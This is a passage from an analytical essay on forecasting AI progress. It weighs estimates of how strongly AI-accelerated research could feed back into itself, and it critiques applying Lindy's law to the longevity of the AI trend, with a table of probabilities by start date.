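Cotra reached a more dramatic conclusion, guessing that doubling overall progress takes about a tenfold increase in research labour. Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, which raises the guess to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. Cotra argues that if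 the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The squaring step depends on the equal weights. With labour's weight at 0.67 instead of 0.5, labour would need to rise only about three- to fivefold before the allowance for harder ideas. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace, returns to labour are diminishing steeply, which also makes a runaway loop harder to sustain. With equal weights, each doubling of efficiency would have to multiply labour by more than four for $r$ to pass 1.

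The forecasters at AI Futures are more confident than Davidson. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would prefer it to its whole human research staff.

Naam (2026) disagrees in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The OpenAI estimates above imply a shortfall of only about 1.6 times, if labour doubles with efficiency. Naam wrote in September, before METR's report, but hasn't changed position since. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is also sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave a runaway loop on fixed compute a 10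 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures put it above 50%.

Even the sceptic's 10 to 20% is too high to leave out of a three-year forecast. A forecaster also can't simply subtract the effect of a compute slowdown from the trend, because AI research could speed up just as spending levels off. There isn't enough public evidence to determine how strong the loop is. Companies could provide better evidence by reporting how much AI speeds up their research, and how that changes when experiments get less compute.

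### If we know nothing about the causes

For people who don't trust any of these models, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post suggests falling back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and, by this rule, should last about seven more. Alexander puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

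The arithmetic is right for one version of the law, which assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A seven-year-old trend ends within two years only if at least seven-ninths of its life is over, and the chance of that is two-ninths, or 22%. More generally, the chance that a trend of age $a$ ends within $t$ years is $t/(a+t)$.

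In this version, however, seven years is the median remaining life, and the average is infinite because a few trends last an extremely long time. Alexander says "on average", and an average of seven years gives a different answer. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the distribution that follows when average remaining life is proportional to age. If average remaining life equals age, a trend of age $a$ has a $\left(\frac{a}{a+t}\right)^2$ chance of surviving another $t$ years, and the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years rises to 40%. For a trend with the same risk of ending every year and an average of seven years left, that chance is 25%.

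| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Median remaining life equals age | Average remaining life equals age | Constant yearly risk, average equals age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, the rise of deep learning | 14 years | 13% | 23% | 13% |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% | 20% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 40% | 25% |
| 2024, the speed-up | 2 years | 50% | 75% | 63% |

The answer ranges from 13% to 75%, depending mostly on the start date. Alexander describes the law as a forecast of when a trend will next change shape. By that definition, the 2024 speed-up counts as a change, so the present pace began then and the 2024 row is the relevant one. The next change could be another acceleration, so none of these figures is the probability of a slowdown.

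The random-moment assumption is also doubtful, because people ask how long a trend will last when it has become unusually steep or important, and those moments aren't spread evenly over its life. Alexander recommends the law only under "true ignorance" and thinks it is better to understand the process. Forecasters who know how long data centres take to build and what the banks expect companies to spend in 2028 aren't in that position, so for them the law is at most a rough check.
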